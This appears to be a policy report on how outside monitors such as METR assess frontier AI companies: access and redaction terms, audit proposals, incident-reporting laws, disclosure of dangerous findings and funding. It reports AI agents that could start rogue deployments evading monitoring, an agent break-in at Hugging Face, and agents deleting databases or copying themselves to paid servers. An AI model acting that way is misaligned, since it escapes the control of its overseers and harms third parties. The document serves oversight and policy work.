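Means, motive and opportunity correspond closely to capability, propensity and safeguards, and assessing each requires a different kind of access. METR needed the internal models to assess means, since the public ones might have been weaker. The models' raw reasoning helped it assess motive. Opportunity depended on how each company monitored its agents, which METR could learn about mainly from the companies. METR also used its own tests of public models, the red-teaming at Anthropic and published research.

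METR concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments" (groups of agents running without people's knowledge or permission), but could not have made them highly robust against security measures and monitoring.

That conclusion covers the four companies together. METR tried not to invite comparisons between them, so a reader cannot tell which company had the weakest controls. The combined conclusion may be enough for a minister asking whether the industry needs rules, but it is much less useful to a customer choosing a supplier or a regulator deciding which company to examine first.

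### What the companies could withhold

The participants had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response to comments. Under some earlier arrangements, METR had needed a company's approval to publish an evaluation.

However, any company could leave the pilot silently, for any reason, until it approved the use of its non-public information. A company with embarrassing evidence has the strongest reason to leave. Four companies stayed to the end, but readers can't tell from the report whether any others started and withdrew. The terms may therefore have made the industry look safer than it was, even if every sentence in the report is accurate.

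The companies could also redact non-public facts about themselves or have METR anonymise them. METR flagged a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledges that this judgement was subjective. Some details that supported its main claims were removed without a note.

METR is unusually frank that its dependence on good working relationships with the companies affected the design of the pilot, including the silent exit, as well as smaller decisions. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, and it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions, and a careful assessor might well drop a claim it can't defend. But an assessor that didn't need to be invited back might have tried harder to find out whether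 the claim was true.

### Reviews at Anthropic in October and November 2026

METR did its later work at Anthropic under different terms, and the most recently published report was not always the one produced under the newest terms.

| METR's work | Main non-public material | Control over publication | Redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-company pilot, February–March | Internal models, raw reasoning, company information | No company approval, but silent exit | METR flagged only those it thought highly relevant |
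| Review of misalignment risk, October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Anthropic could veto the review | None |
| Assessment of research acceleration, November | Internal data, interviews, private risk report | METR could share its main conclusions freely | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) appeared on 20 October, five days after Anthropic announced a more open arrangement. The reviewers explain that METR had agreed to the work before then. They based their fairly brief review solely on the internal version of Anthropic's August report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during the publication process.

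A company's veto over publication can distort the public record. Suppose assessors write ten reviews, four of them critical, and companies block half of the critical ones. The public then sees six favourable reviews and two critical ones, so the critical share falls from 40% to 25%. Nothing suggests that Anthropic has blocked critical reviews, and METR's harsh verdict of May 2026 did appear. But readers can't treat a lack of bad reviews as evidence of safety when companies are able to block them.

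METR's November work, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, was far more extensive. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working on it for just over eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and AI use. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR still did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

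METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3. The benchmark analysis used Anthropic's version of Epoch's Capabilities Index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable versions of the analysis gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration at the time of the assessment. If the speed-up is twofold and the causes add together, Anthropic would have been improving its models at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's contribution.

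METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and that it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative from the public version. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, and warned that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. The benchmark results alone are compatible with anything from almost no acceleration to nearly a threefold one, so a reader who accepts the twofold figure is relying heavily on METR's judgement.

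News coverage left out much of this. AP (2026) reported in its opening summary that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but did not mention there that the finding was restricted to well-specified tasks.

Access still changed what the public learned. Anthropic's public report in August described its research as significantly faster thanks to AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below 2, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR used the private figures to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 on one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026),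 METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought they might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold already. Someone who read only the public report would have had little reason to suspect that the result was so close.

### Employee-like access without a veto

The more open arrangement dates from 15 October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment. They can publish their conclusions without a veto, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

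METR had published a statement of its approach to risk assessment a day earlier. In line with its transparency principles, METR had the right in the November assessment to disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. This is an improvement on the pilot, in which METR mentioned redactions only when it thought them highly relevant, though readers still can't see the redacted evidence.

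Critics think such terms don't address the main problem. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replies that Anthropic can remove METR whenever it likes, whereas a bank can't opt out of supervision. SE Gyges also objects to METR's ties with the industry and to its small size (about 35 employees, compared with Anthropic's thousands).

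As the objection says, METR can publish a warning but can't make Anthropic fix anything or continue to give it access. The access was still useful, since sharing transcripts with METR led to the discovery of the fourth intrusion, and METR's reading of the private report revealed how close the research estimate was to 2. Voluntary access can produce good evidence while a company cooperates, but a government that wants evidence from an unwilling company will need a legal right to it.

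### Companies' reasons for confidentiality

Anthropic says it withholds some safety-relevant information because it could help malicious actors, and some because it is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing and training. It said it made the November redactions to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

The security reason for withholding information is strongest while a flaw still exists. A detailed account of how to evade a monitoring system would be dangerous while the system is in use, but the danger usually shrinks once the company has fixed the flaw, so delayed publication would often be better than permanent secrecy. Commercial reasons for secrecy last longer, and outsiders have difficulty checking them because a fact that would help a competitor may also embarrass the company. Companies should at least give the reason for each redaction,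 so that the assessor can challenge a weak one.

The argument about accelerating competitors has some merit. If Anthropic has found an especially effective way to use AI in research, publishing the details could speed up the process that worries METR. But the people trying to judge how dangerous that process is need to know how it works.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues for publishing as much of the underlying evidence as possible. Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, gives three reasons. Companies could copy one another's safety methods, which in practice they learn about mainly from public documents. Scientists outside the industry, who would suffer from a catastrophe but gain much less from faster progress, could help set standards. Readers could tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one.

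The first of these benefits conflicts with Anthropic's reason for its redactions, because Cotra wants competitors to learn from the evidence. The conflict is mild when the evidence concerns only safeguards, but severe when the same facts explain both how a company controls its agents and how it gets more research out of them. Assessors could reduce the conflict by separating these two kinds of information wherever possible and pressing hardest for publication of the safety evidence. Cotra accepts that perfect transparency is impossible. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, for instance, included an appendix on methods but not METR's prompts or code.

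### The proposal for professional auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., January 2026) proposes a profession modelled partly on financial auditing. Auditors would use confidential information to check developers' claims about safety and security, and to compare the developers' systems and practices with agreed standards. The public would get conclusions it could trust without seeing all of that information. Many of the contributors work for organisations that assess AI developers or models, including METR, Apollo Research and SaferAI, so they know the practical difficulties but also have a stake in the proposal.

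Their audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended model behaviour, information security, and wider social effects such as addiction to AI. Like METR, they want to assess the whole company, because harm can come from a model that customers never use or from a poor internal decision.

The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, which state how much confidence an audit can provide:

- AAL-1 is the best of current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the starting point for all frontier AI.
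- AAL-2 involves more non-public information, less reliance on the company's word and a broader look at company-level risk. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
- AAL-3 would take still fewer of the company's claims for granted, but it is not yet technically or organisationally feasible.
- AAL-4 would allow auditors to rule out significant deception by the company, and it isn't feasible yet either.

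Nobody can yet carry out an audit at the top level, so an assessor today has to assume to some degree that the company has not hidden anything important. METR's four-company pilot had some features of AAL-2, such as access to non-public information and company-level scope, but its silent exit term would be unusual in a financial audit.

Brundage and colleagues also describe ways to protect secrets without excluding auditors. A few auditors could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement, or an AI system could summarise information too sensitive to share directly. The public might get a redacted report while the company's board, executives and in some cases a regulator receive the full one. For the November assessment, somebody with authority over Anthropic could then at least examine the evidence that the public can't.

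An audit can go out of date within days, so each conclusion should state the conditions under which it holds and lapse when they change. For example, METR's conclusion from early 2026 applies to the internal agents of that period. No one should rely on it for reassurance once a company has a much stronger model or loosens its monitoring.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be accredited, and a separate body to be able to withdraw that accreditation, to keep standards high. They also suggest that governments require audits when buying AI for sensitive uses, which would give companies a reason to cooperate.

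Cotra's main doubt about auditing is that there is little to audit against. Companies' claims about loss of control are too vague to verify, and scientists have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. This is a good argument against certifying a company as safe, but a much weaker one against checking factual claims, such as that a filter screened all the traffic it was supposed to or that staff reviewed the alerts. Auditors could start with those claims while other researchers investigate the questions that nobody yet knows how to audit.

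### Terms to seek and details to check

An assessor has the most bargaining power before the company can use its name in an announcement. It should try to get these terms in writing at that point:

- The assessor publishes its conclusions without the company's approval, after a short fixed period in which the company can point out factual errors.
- The company may redact only for agreed reasons, and the assessor may disclose what kind of evidence is missing, why, and whether the conclusions depend on it.
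- The list of participants is public from the start, and so is any withdrawal.
- The assessor gets the strongest internal models with their raw reasoning, and chooses for itself which transcripts and records to examine.
- The assessor can question staff privately and ask for more material when an answer raises a new problem.
- The company's board receives the unredacted report, as does a regulator where one has the authority to see it.
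- The company reports any change that could invalidate the conclusions, and the assessor may tell the public.

If a company won't accept all of these terms, the right to publish should usually take priority over deeper access. An assessment that a company can suppress may help its engineers, but it gives the public nothing to rely on. One exception is an urgent flaw, where getting the company to fix it matters more than publicizing it.

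Readers should first check which models and dates an assessment covers, and whether the assessor used the models or only read about them. They should then check who could have stopped publication and what the company removed. METR's Lucas Sato, for example, explained that the redactions in the 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 covered details of the questions METR asked OpenAI, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report. He said none of them affected METR's conclusions.

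An assessor may confirm that redactions do not change its conclusions without judging whether the redactions were justified. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 report, METR said it had not examined whether Anthropic was right to leave out the non-public evidence. A report with no note about redactions may still have had material removed, as some passages of METR's pilot did.

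## Exchanging findings with companies, governments and other monitors

An assessor with excellent access to one company still knows little about its competitors, or about what criminals are doing with that company's models. Different organisations do different parts of the monitoring, and most can't make anyone act on what they find.

| Job | Who does it now | What the others need from them |
|---|---|---|
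| Testing models | AI Security Institute, METR, Concordia AI, Gray Swan | Scores with the exact model version and test conditions |
| Collecting incidents | AI Incident Database, OECD | Dated cases that name the model version |
| Estimating risk | SaferAI, Forecasting Research Institute | The estimate, and the assumption that most needs checking |
| Acting | Developers, regulators, cloud companies, likely victims such as banks | What they changed, and when |

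The last row is easy to forget. If a developer repairs a filter after a warning and doesn't tell the tester, nobody outside the company will know why the next score improved.

None of the parties in the table can see every sign of an incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that the signs of a single incident may be scattered among the model's developer, a cloud provider and the company whose app uses the model. It cites a study of failures in generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

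Nobody has authority over all the companies, governments and other monitors involved. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that companies will therefore invest too little in preparing to respond together, because each company bears its own costs while everyone shares the benefit.

### Records that other organisations can use

Suppose an AI product has 40 recorded incidents in a year, 20 in the first nine months under one model and 20 in the last three under a newer one. If people used the product equally throughout, the monthly rate tripled when the model changed, from about 2.2 to 6.7. A database that records only the product's name would show 40 incidents and give no reason to recheck the new model's test results.

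A shared identifier should therefore include the developer, the model, the dated version and the safeguards in place. For an open-weight model, it can also include a digital fingerprint of the model's files, which changes if anyone alters them.

Incident forms differ in the information they collect about the system. Sidhu and colleagues compare three. The European Commission's form has fields for an EU database number, a serial number and software versions. A proposal from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, would collect technical documentation such as system cards. The OECD's framework focuses more on how people were using the system and how much it did on its own. The three sets of records would be hard to merge because they have few fields in common.

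Their own template requires the name and version of each model involved, the start, detection and end dates, who was affected, the types of harm and the suspected causes. Reporters mark each date as known, estimated or unknown. The body that receives the first report gives it an ID that later reports about the same event can cite. The template defines the end date as the day the system returned to normal, while the Commission's form doesn't specify whether it means the day the system was repaired or the day the harm ended. This template seems the best starting point for a monitor, but the field for safeguards in force should be required instead of optional.

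Severity is harder to standardise. Even the MIT tracker's own reviewers agreed only modestly on it, so a "4 out of 5" from another organisation means little by itself. Monitors should also exchange the facts behind the rating, such as the number of people injured, the money lost and how long the disruption lasted. Recipients can then rate the incident on whatever scale they use, which they couldn't do reliably from the rating alone.

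Mengesha notes that in the nuclear industry, the International Atomic Energy Agency's standard classifications let organisations understand an event quickly, without negotiating over terms in the middle of a crisis. AI incidents fit into categories less neatly. For example, a cyberattack that disables a biology laboratory's safety systems belongs in both the cyber and biological categories.

### Reporting, sharing and emergency response

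A common format doesn't settle who should receive a record or whether anyone must send it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from May, separates three activities that people often confuse:

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | Continuously | After a defined event, by a deadline | As soon as someone identifies an incident |
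| Direction | Among all participants | Usually from a company to an authority | Depends on the incident |
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Oversight | Containing the damage and recovering |
| Obligation | Voluntary | Usually legal | Mostly up to the affected developer |

The Forum thinks near misses generally belong in the first column. A legal duty needs a clear trigger, and near misses are hard to define. If the trigger is too broad, companies will send the authority too many minor reports, and each company will interpret the rule differently. Companies may also stop discussing early warnings with one another if doing so could lead to a mandatory report or a penalty.

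These are good reasons, though the Forum represents the companies that would have to report. Its members signed their own voluntary sharing agreement in March 2025. The agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats to models and dangerous capabilities, and recipients may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes. So far, the pilot includes only Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum says that shared information has led to concrete improvements at its members, but relying on voluntary channels like this one has a drawback, because public monitors do not learn about near misses that are shared only there.

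Sidhu and colleagues report that some researchers want mandatory reporting to include near misses, and that AI has no widely adopted system for collecting them. In American aviation, pilots can voluntarily and confidentially report near misses to NASA, which has no power to punish them. An independent monitor could collect similar reports from AI companies on a small scale. METR has already published two agent incidents that companies shared anonymously.

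In the July attack on Hugging Face, the agents broke into another company, so it was more than a near miss. Voluntary sharing is a poor substitute for a duty to report such attacks, but it is reasonable for near misses, such as an agent reaching the internet and stopping there.

Emergency response needs staff and procedures that a reporting law doesn't provide. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), OpenAI describes response plans with escalation thresholds and staff on call. The institute found no information on a serious-incident reporting framework at Google DeepMind. Outsiders can't tell from a company's description of its plan how well the plan would work.

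Mengesha proposes a registry to expose gaps between organizations' response plans before an incident. A public authority would publish scenarios, such as a model copying itself out of a company's control. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. The registry's staff could then notice if, say, a developer's plan relied on a cloud company to shut down servers and the cloud company's plan didn't mention it. Mengesha acknowledges that companies would resist making specific commitments because vague plans leave them free to bargain. A monitor could start with a much smaller version by asking its contacts what they would do if a particular test score crossed a threshold.

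### What companies must report now

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. There are four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage
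- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

The EU's AI Act defines "serious incident" more broadly, to include serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; and breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights.

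| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Events before any harm | Only a model's deception of its developer | None |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | For high-risk systems, 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority in 24-hour cases | National market surveillance authorities for high-risk systems, the Commission's AI Office for the most capable general-purpose models |
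| What the public sees | An anonymised yearly summary, starting in 2027 | The Act does not require publication of individual reports |

California's reports would be hard to use for monitoring even if they were public. The law's text, which Counsel Stack reproduces, requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model, but not the model's version. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that the reports are also exempt from public-records requests. The yearly summary will probably include little about individual cases, because there are so few frontier developers that almost any detail would identify one.

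Large developers must also send the office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another schedule they choose. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, members of the public can submit incident reports too. A monitor that learns of a qualifying incident can therefore report it without waiting for the developer.

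The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) notes that only the attorney general can enforce SB 53, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The advocacy group ARI objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies comply and must rely on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

### How SB 53 has worked so far

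In the law's first big test, California said that the Hugging Face attack did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Three of the law's four definitions of a reportable incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm, which a break-in at a software company will rarely cause. The public learned of the attack because OpenAI chose to disclose it.

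OpenAI then asked California to strengthen the law it had once opposed. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents, meaning conduct that could defeat another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which embarrassed OpenAI. Other gaps would remain, because the proposal would not cover an agent that deleted its own user's database or copied itself to servers it had paid for.

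On 16 November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and accuses the company of misleading the public about how unsafe its products are. These are allegations, but the case could make more evidence public than a confidential report would have.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study published six days earlier, is more hopeful about the law's design. It describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence, in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the reasoning, and government bodies check the claims. Ziosi and colleagues say California must still strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that enough information on serious incidents reaches the government. The government's ability to check companies' claims is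 therefore unfinished, which is close to ARI's complaint. They also expect early decisions about which companies to cover, how much detail to require and how to sort incident information to shape the state's approach for years. Since finishing work on the study, one of its 13 authors has joined the office that receives the reports and another has joined Anthropic.

New York and Illinois have followed California in enacting incident-reporting laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). New York's final text uses California's definition of a critical safety incident. This makes reports from New York and California easier to compare, but it also gives New York's law the gap that the Hugging Face attack exposed.

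### A proposal for mandatory testing

Incident reports arrive only after something has gone wrong. In *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026), Microsoft calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. It argues that their capabilities may be new and poorly understood, and that governments have expertise and sensitive data that companies lack. The results would inform decisions about which models may be released and with which safeguards. Microsoft also wants protected channels for reporting near misses, separate from the mandatory reporting of critical incidents, much as the Frontier Model Forum does.

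Compulsory tests would stop companies from quietly leaving an assessment. The public wouldn't necessarily learn more, since a government could keep every result to itself. A monitor commenting on the proposal should ask for at least the overall result, the model version and the test conditions to be published.

### When a finding is too dangerous to publish in full

A monitor may also have to keep some of its own findings secret. For example, a tester might find a short prompt that makes models from four companies, including one open-weight model, give usable help with a chemical weapon.

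Telling the developers is the obvious first step, because they can repair the three hosted models for every user at once. Many already have a way to receive reports. Of the 11 companies that Sidhu and colleagues surveyed, eight explicitly offer rewards for reporting flaws. But a company may dispute the finding, delay the repair or press the tester to stay silent. The open-weight developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. A tester who contacts only one company also leaves the other three exposed.

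Delaying publication gives developers time to fix the problem, and setting a fixed date encourages them to do so. But somebody else may find the prompt before then. If the chance of that is 20% a month, the cumulative chance is 49% after three months and 93% after a year, so an open-ended delay protects much less than it seems to. A delay can't lead to a complete repair of the open-weight model, so it helps there only if others can use the time to prepare, such as the suppliers who screen orders for dangerous chemicals.

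The tester could instead publish the score without the method, as Gray Swan does. Readers get a warning and can compare models. But they can't check the result, the company can dismiss it, and attackers learn which model is worth attacking. The tester can address the first two problems by asking a second organisation to reproduce the result. It can also publish a digital fingerprint of the full method, which keeps the method secret now but lets the tester prove later that it existed on that date.

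Officials who are briefed privately can warn hospitals or police, and may know whether any real group is close to using such help. The AI Security Institute mainly gave private briefings in its first years. But officials may do nothing, or keep a flaw secret because their own agencies want to exploit it, and the public can't hold them to account for a warning it never heard about. Briefing only one government can also make a monitor look partisan abroad.

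Combining these steps is usually best. The tester should tell all four developers and a government contact on the same day and set a date for publication. On that date, it should publish which models were affected, how serious the problem was and whether each company fixed it. It should withhold the method for as long as it would still work, which may be forever for the open-weight model. If attackers appear to have the prompt already, the tester should issue the warning sooner. The monitor should write this policy before it needs it, because a company's objections are easier to resist when there is already a rule.

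### Unsolved problems in incident governance

Sidhu and colleagues list 17 open problems, and several of them would remain even if every organisation wanted to cooperate.

There is no settled way to count AI incidents. If a model gives the same harmful advice to 10,000 people, a database could record one incident or 10,000. The boundary between an incident and a near miss is also unsettled. A shared convention could handle both problems well enough for monitors to exchange findings. For example, it could record each underlying fault once, with a separate count of the people affected.

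Categories also go out of date. A scheme designed before today's language models that sorted incidents by technology would now put most cases under "other". Revising the categories fixes that but means new data can't be compared with earlier years. Different schemes can coexist, since one may classify causes and another harms. Conflicting legal definitions are a bigger problem because they determine what a company has to report.

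Deciding who should look for incidents is much harder when each organisation sees only part of the evidence. Investigators need detailed logs, but those logs contain users' private conversations, and attackers can sometimes identify people even after a company has removed their names. More sensitive detection produces more alerts than staff can review. A shared template will not solve these problems, because somebody has to decide how much privacy and staff time to give up for better evidence.

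There is also no agreement on what a report is for. A regulator deciding whether to investigate needs a few facts quickly, while a researcher looking for the cause needs technical detail that may take weeks to establish. Sidhu and colleagues suggest a short initial report followed by fuller ones. The Frontier Model Forum warns that requiring a finished analysis by the deadline will produce unreliable reports. Finally, nobody has established which forecasting methods from fields such as aviation and epidemiology would work for AI incidents, particularly for new kinds of failure.

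### Exchange across borders

Chinese monitors already test Western models, and Western monitors test Chinese ones, but they mostly learn of each other's results from what is published.

They do agree on much of what needs doing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) sets out an agenda that followed a meeting in Singapore in May. Its steering committee included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Brian Tse of Concordia AI, Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab and Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum. The more than 100 contributors came from 13 countries and included staff of the UK's AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei. One of the priorities is shared reporting of serious cyber incidents that involve AI.

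The agreement is encouraging, but the contributors took part as individuals, and the document is a research agenda. It neither requires anyone to send reports nor provides a channel for sending them. The Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement does provide a channel, but it has no Chinese members.

Mengesha cites the International Health Regulations as a model for AI. They require countries to notify the World Health Organization of any event that may be an international health emergency within 24 hours of assessing it, even if some facts are still uncertain. Microsoft proposes that countries name national contact points, agree on common incident fields, set up secure channels and rehearse their response to a serious incident together. Naming contact points would take the least effort and be useful immediately, because an agent that escapes in one country may attack a company in another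 within hours.

Monitors can exchange definitions, incident IDs and overall scores with little risk because these are hard to misuse. A working method for breaking safeguards could be used directly in an attack, so few governments would let their institutes send one to a rival. A good first project would be for a Chinese and a Western laboratory to run the same published test on the same open-weight model and compare their results. If the scores differed, they could look for the cause in their prompts, software or grading without revealing anything secret.

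## Keeping a monitoring organisation independent, funded and secure

Every arrangement for exchanging findings works only if the monitors stay in operation and people continue to trust them. Both depend heavily on how much money a monitor has, who provides it and what those funders could ask for in return.

### What a programme pays for every quarter

Published figures cover whole organisations, single grants or single tests, so a new programme has to combine several sources to estimate its budget. Running a test can cost less than building it. AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy network, but GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 attacks on it would have used about $2,000 of computing at the median of $168 a run. Tests with many tasks cost more to run. METR's time-horizon routine takes about 1,000 runs, which would cost $50,000 for every new model at an assumed $50 a run. Epoch AI's *Funders*, a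 list of the research group's larger grants, includes $600,000 in July 2026 for computing alone.

Computing costs are also uneven, because developers decide when to release models. Gray Swan has five model reports dated between 10 and 18 November 2026. A programme that split its computing budget equally between months could run short during such a busy period.

A monitoring organisation has to keep paying for new tests as models improve. In November 2025 METR reported that most of the tasks used for its original time horizon estimates took people eight hours or less, and that leading models could already complete many of them. At an assumed $100 an hour, timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would cost $320,000, excluding the cost of testing models. Collections of attacks also need replacing. Gray Swan has paid over $1 million in prizes to people who attack models in its competitions,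 and *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports $300,000 in prize money for the new version.

SaferAI estimates that asking human experts about one cyber scenario costs $10,000 and takes eight weeks. Covering all nine of its scenarios would cost $90,000, and a small team couldn't repeat this every quarter even if it had the money. Checking incidents also takes steady work by people who know the subject. The AI Incident Database recorded about 90 incidents a quarter in 2025. Two people spending three hours each on every incident would work 540 hours a quarter, slightly more than one full-time job, and a single serious intrusion could take weeks to check.

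Staff are probably the biggest cost for most programmes. METR had about 35 employees in late 2026. Impala's *Model Evaluation and Threat Research Inc*, a machine-written profile on a website about nonprofits, lists METR's 2025 budget as $8.2 million and its revenue as $13.6 million. These figures are a rough guide at best until someone checks them against METR's tax filings.

AI companies compete with monitoring organisations for staff and can pay more. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that fundraising somewhat limited METR's recruiting, especially given the "skyrocketing" pay at AI companies. In its report on March to June 2026, METR credited donors with helping it hire researchers from top PhD programmes, make some contractors permanent and recruit an experienced chief operating officer. When a tester leaves, the monitor loses that person's knowledge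 of how to get the best performance out of a model, which can change the model's scores. At least two people should therefore know how to run each test.

### Four ways of paying

METR is funded mainly by donations. Its listed supporters include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. It also has a small technical contract with the European AI Office. Donations can pay for work that no customer would buy, and METR's *Why donate?* calls independent funding crucial for pursuing the organisation's most promising research.

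Donors can lose interest, however. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropic support for outside assessment unpredictable and insufficient. According to Impala's profile of METR, no single source provides half or more of its revenue, so losing one donor shouldn't close it. The profile also shows that METR took in $5.4 million more than its budget in 2025. If it saved all of that, it could run for about eight months at its 2025 budget without new income. Epoch AI seems more vulnerable to a single funder's decision. In October 2026 it received $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving, more than METR's entire 2025 revenue.

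The UK government funds the AI Security Institute, which by its own account has built one of the world's largest safety evaluation teams (UK AISI). Few donors would fund a test as slow to build as Zero Energy, and a government institute can also call on official security experts. But ministers can change its purpose as well as its budget. In February 2025 they renamed it from the AI Safety Institute and narrowed its focus to risks that affect security. If its funding stopped, results it had shared only within government might never become public. The institute also helps fund METR, so a cut to its budget could weaken both organisations.

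Gray Swan sells its services to more than 20 customers, including frontier developers and large businesses, according to RegTech Analyst's *Gray Swan raises $40m to make AI deployment secure*. Sales and investors' money let a monitor pay competitive salaries, and work for developers keeps its staff familiar with the newest models. But the company could lose a contract with a developer by publishing a bad score for it. If business declined, a free public tracker would be an obvious thing to cut. Others could still use the published charts and data, which are under an open licence, but they couldn't continue the series without the private test questions.

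Volunteers provide most of the AI Incident Database's intake, with 123 named contributors supplying 84% of all submissions up to mid-2026. This costs little, covers many countries and kinds of harm, and leaves the database with no customer to please, but it makes the database dependent on contributors' spare time and interests. If they left, the number of recorded incidents would fall even if the harm were growing, and the MIT tracker, which has no intake of its own, would show the same false improvement. Volunteers are also poorly suited to testing unreleased models, since developers share those under strict confidentiality.

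Tech Policy Press proposes a fifth way, in which frontier developers would pay into a common AI Assessment Fund. The Frontier Model Forum would bring together the founding members and provide the initial funding. Pooling the money would stop a company from choosing and paying its own examiner. But the Forum is the developers' industry body, and members could still threaten to leave. The fund would be much more convincing if companies committed their contributions for several years and people outside the industry chose the assessors.

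Other organisations accept developers' money directly, with limits. FAR.AI, which publishes the AI Security Leaderboard, caps revenue from for-profit AI developers at 10% of its total, according to its *We are committed to transparency*. With revenue of $5 million, it could lose at most $500,000 if every developer stopped paying. Under *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research instead favours payment by the tested party at market value, as long as the fee never depends on the result. That rule removes the reward for a favourable finding under the current contract, but a tester could still go easy on a developer in the hope of winning the next one. A new programme would do best to fund its core test series with public money or multi-year donations, and use paid work only for extras it could do without.

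### Rules on money, staff and corrections

METR takes no funding from AI companies and no donations made by frontier-company employees or at their direction. The rule in Barnes's post was looser and allowed gifts from employees other than senior decision-makers, as long as these gifts made up less than half of METR's funding. But developers give METR large amounts of free model credits, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

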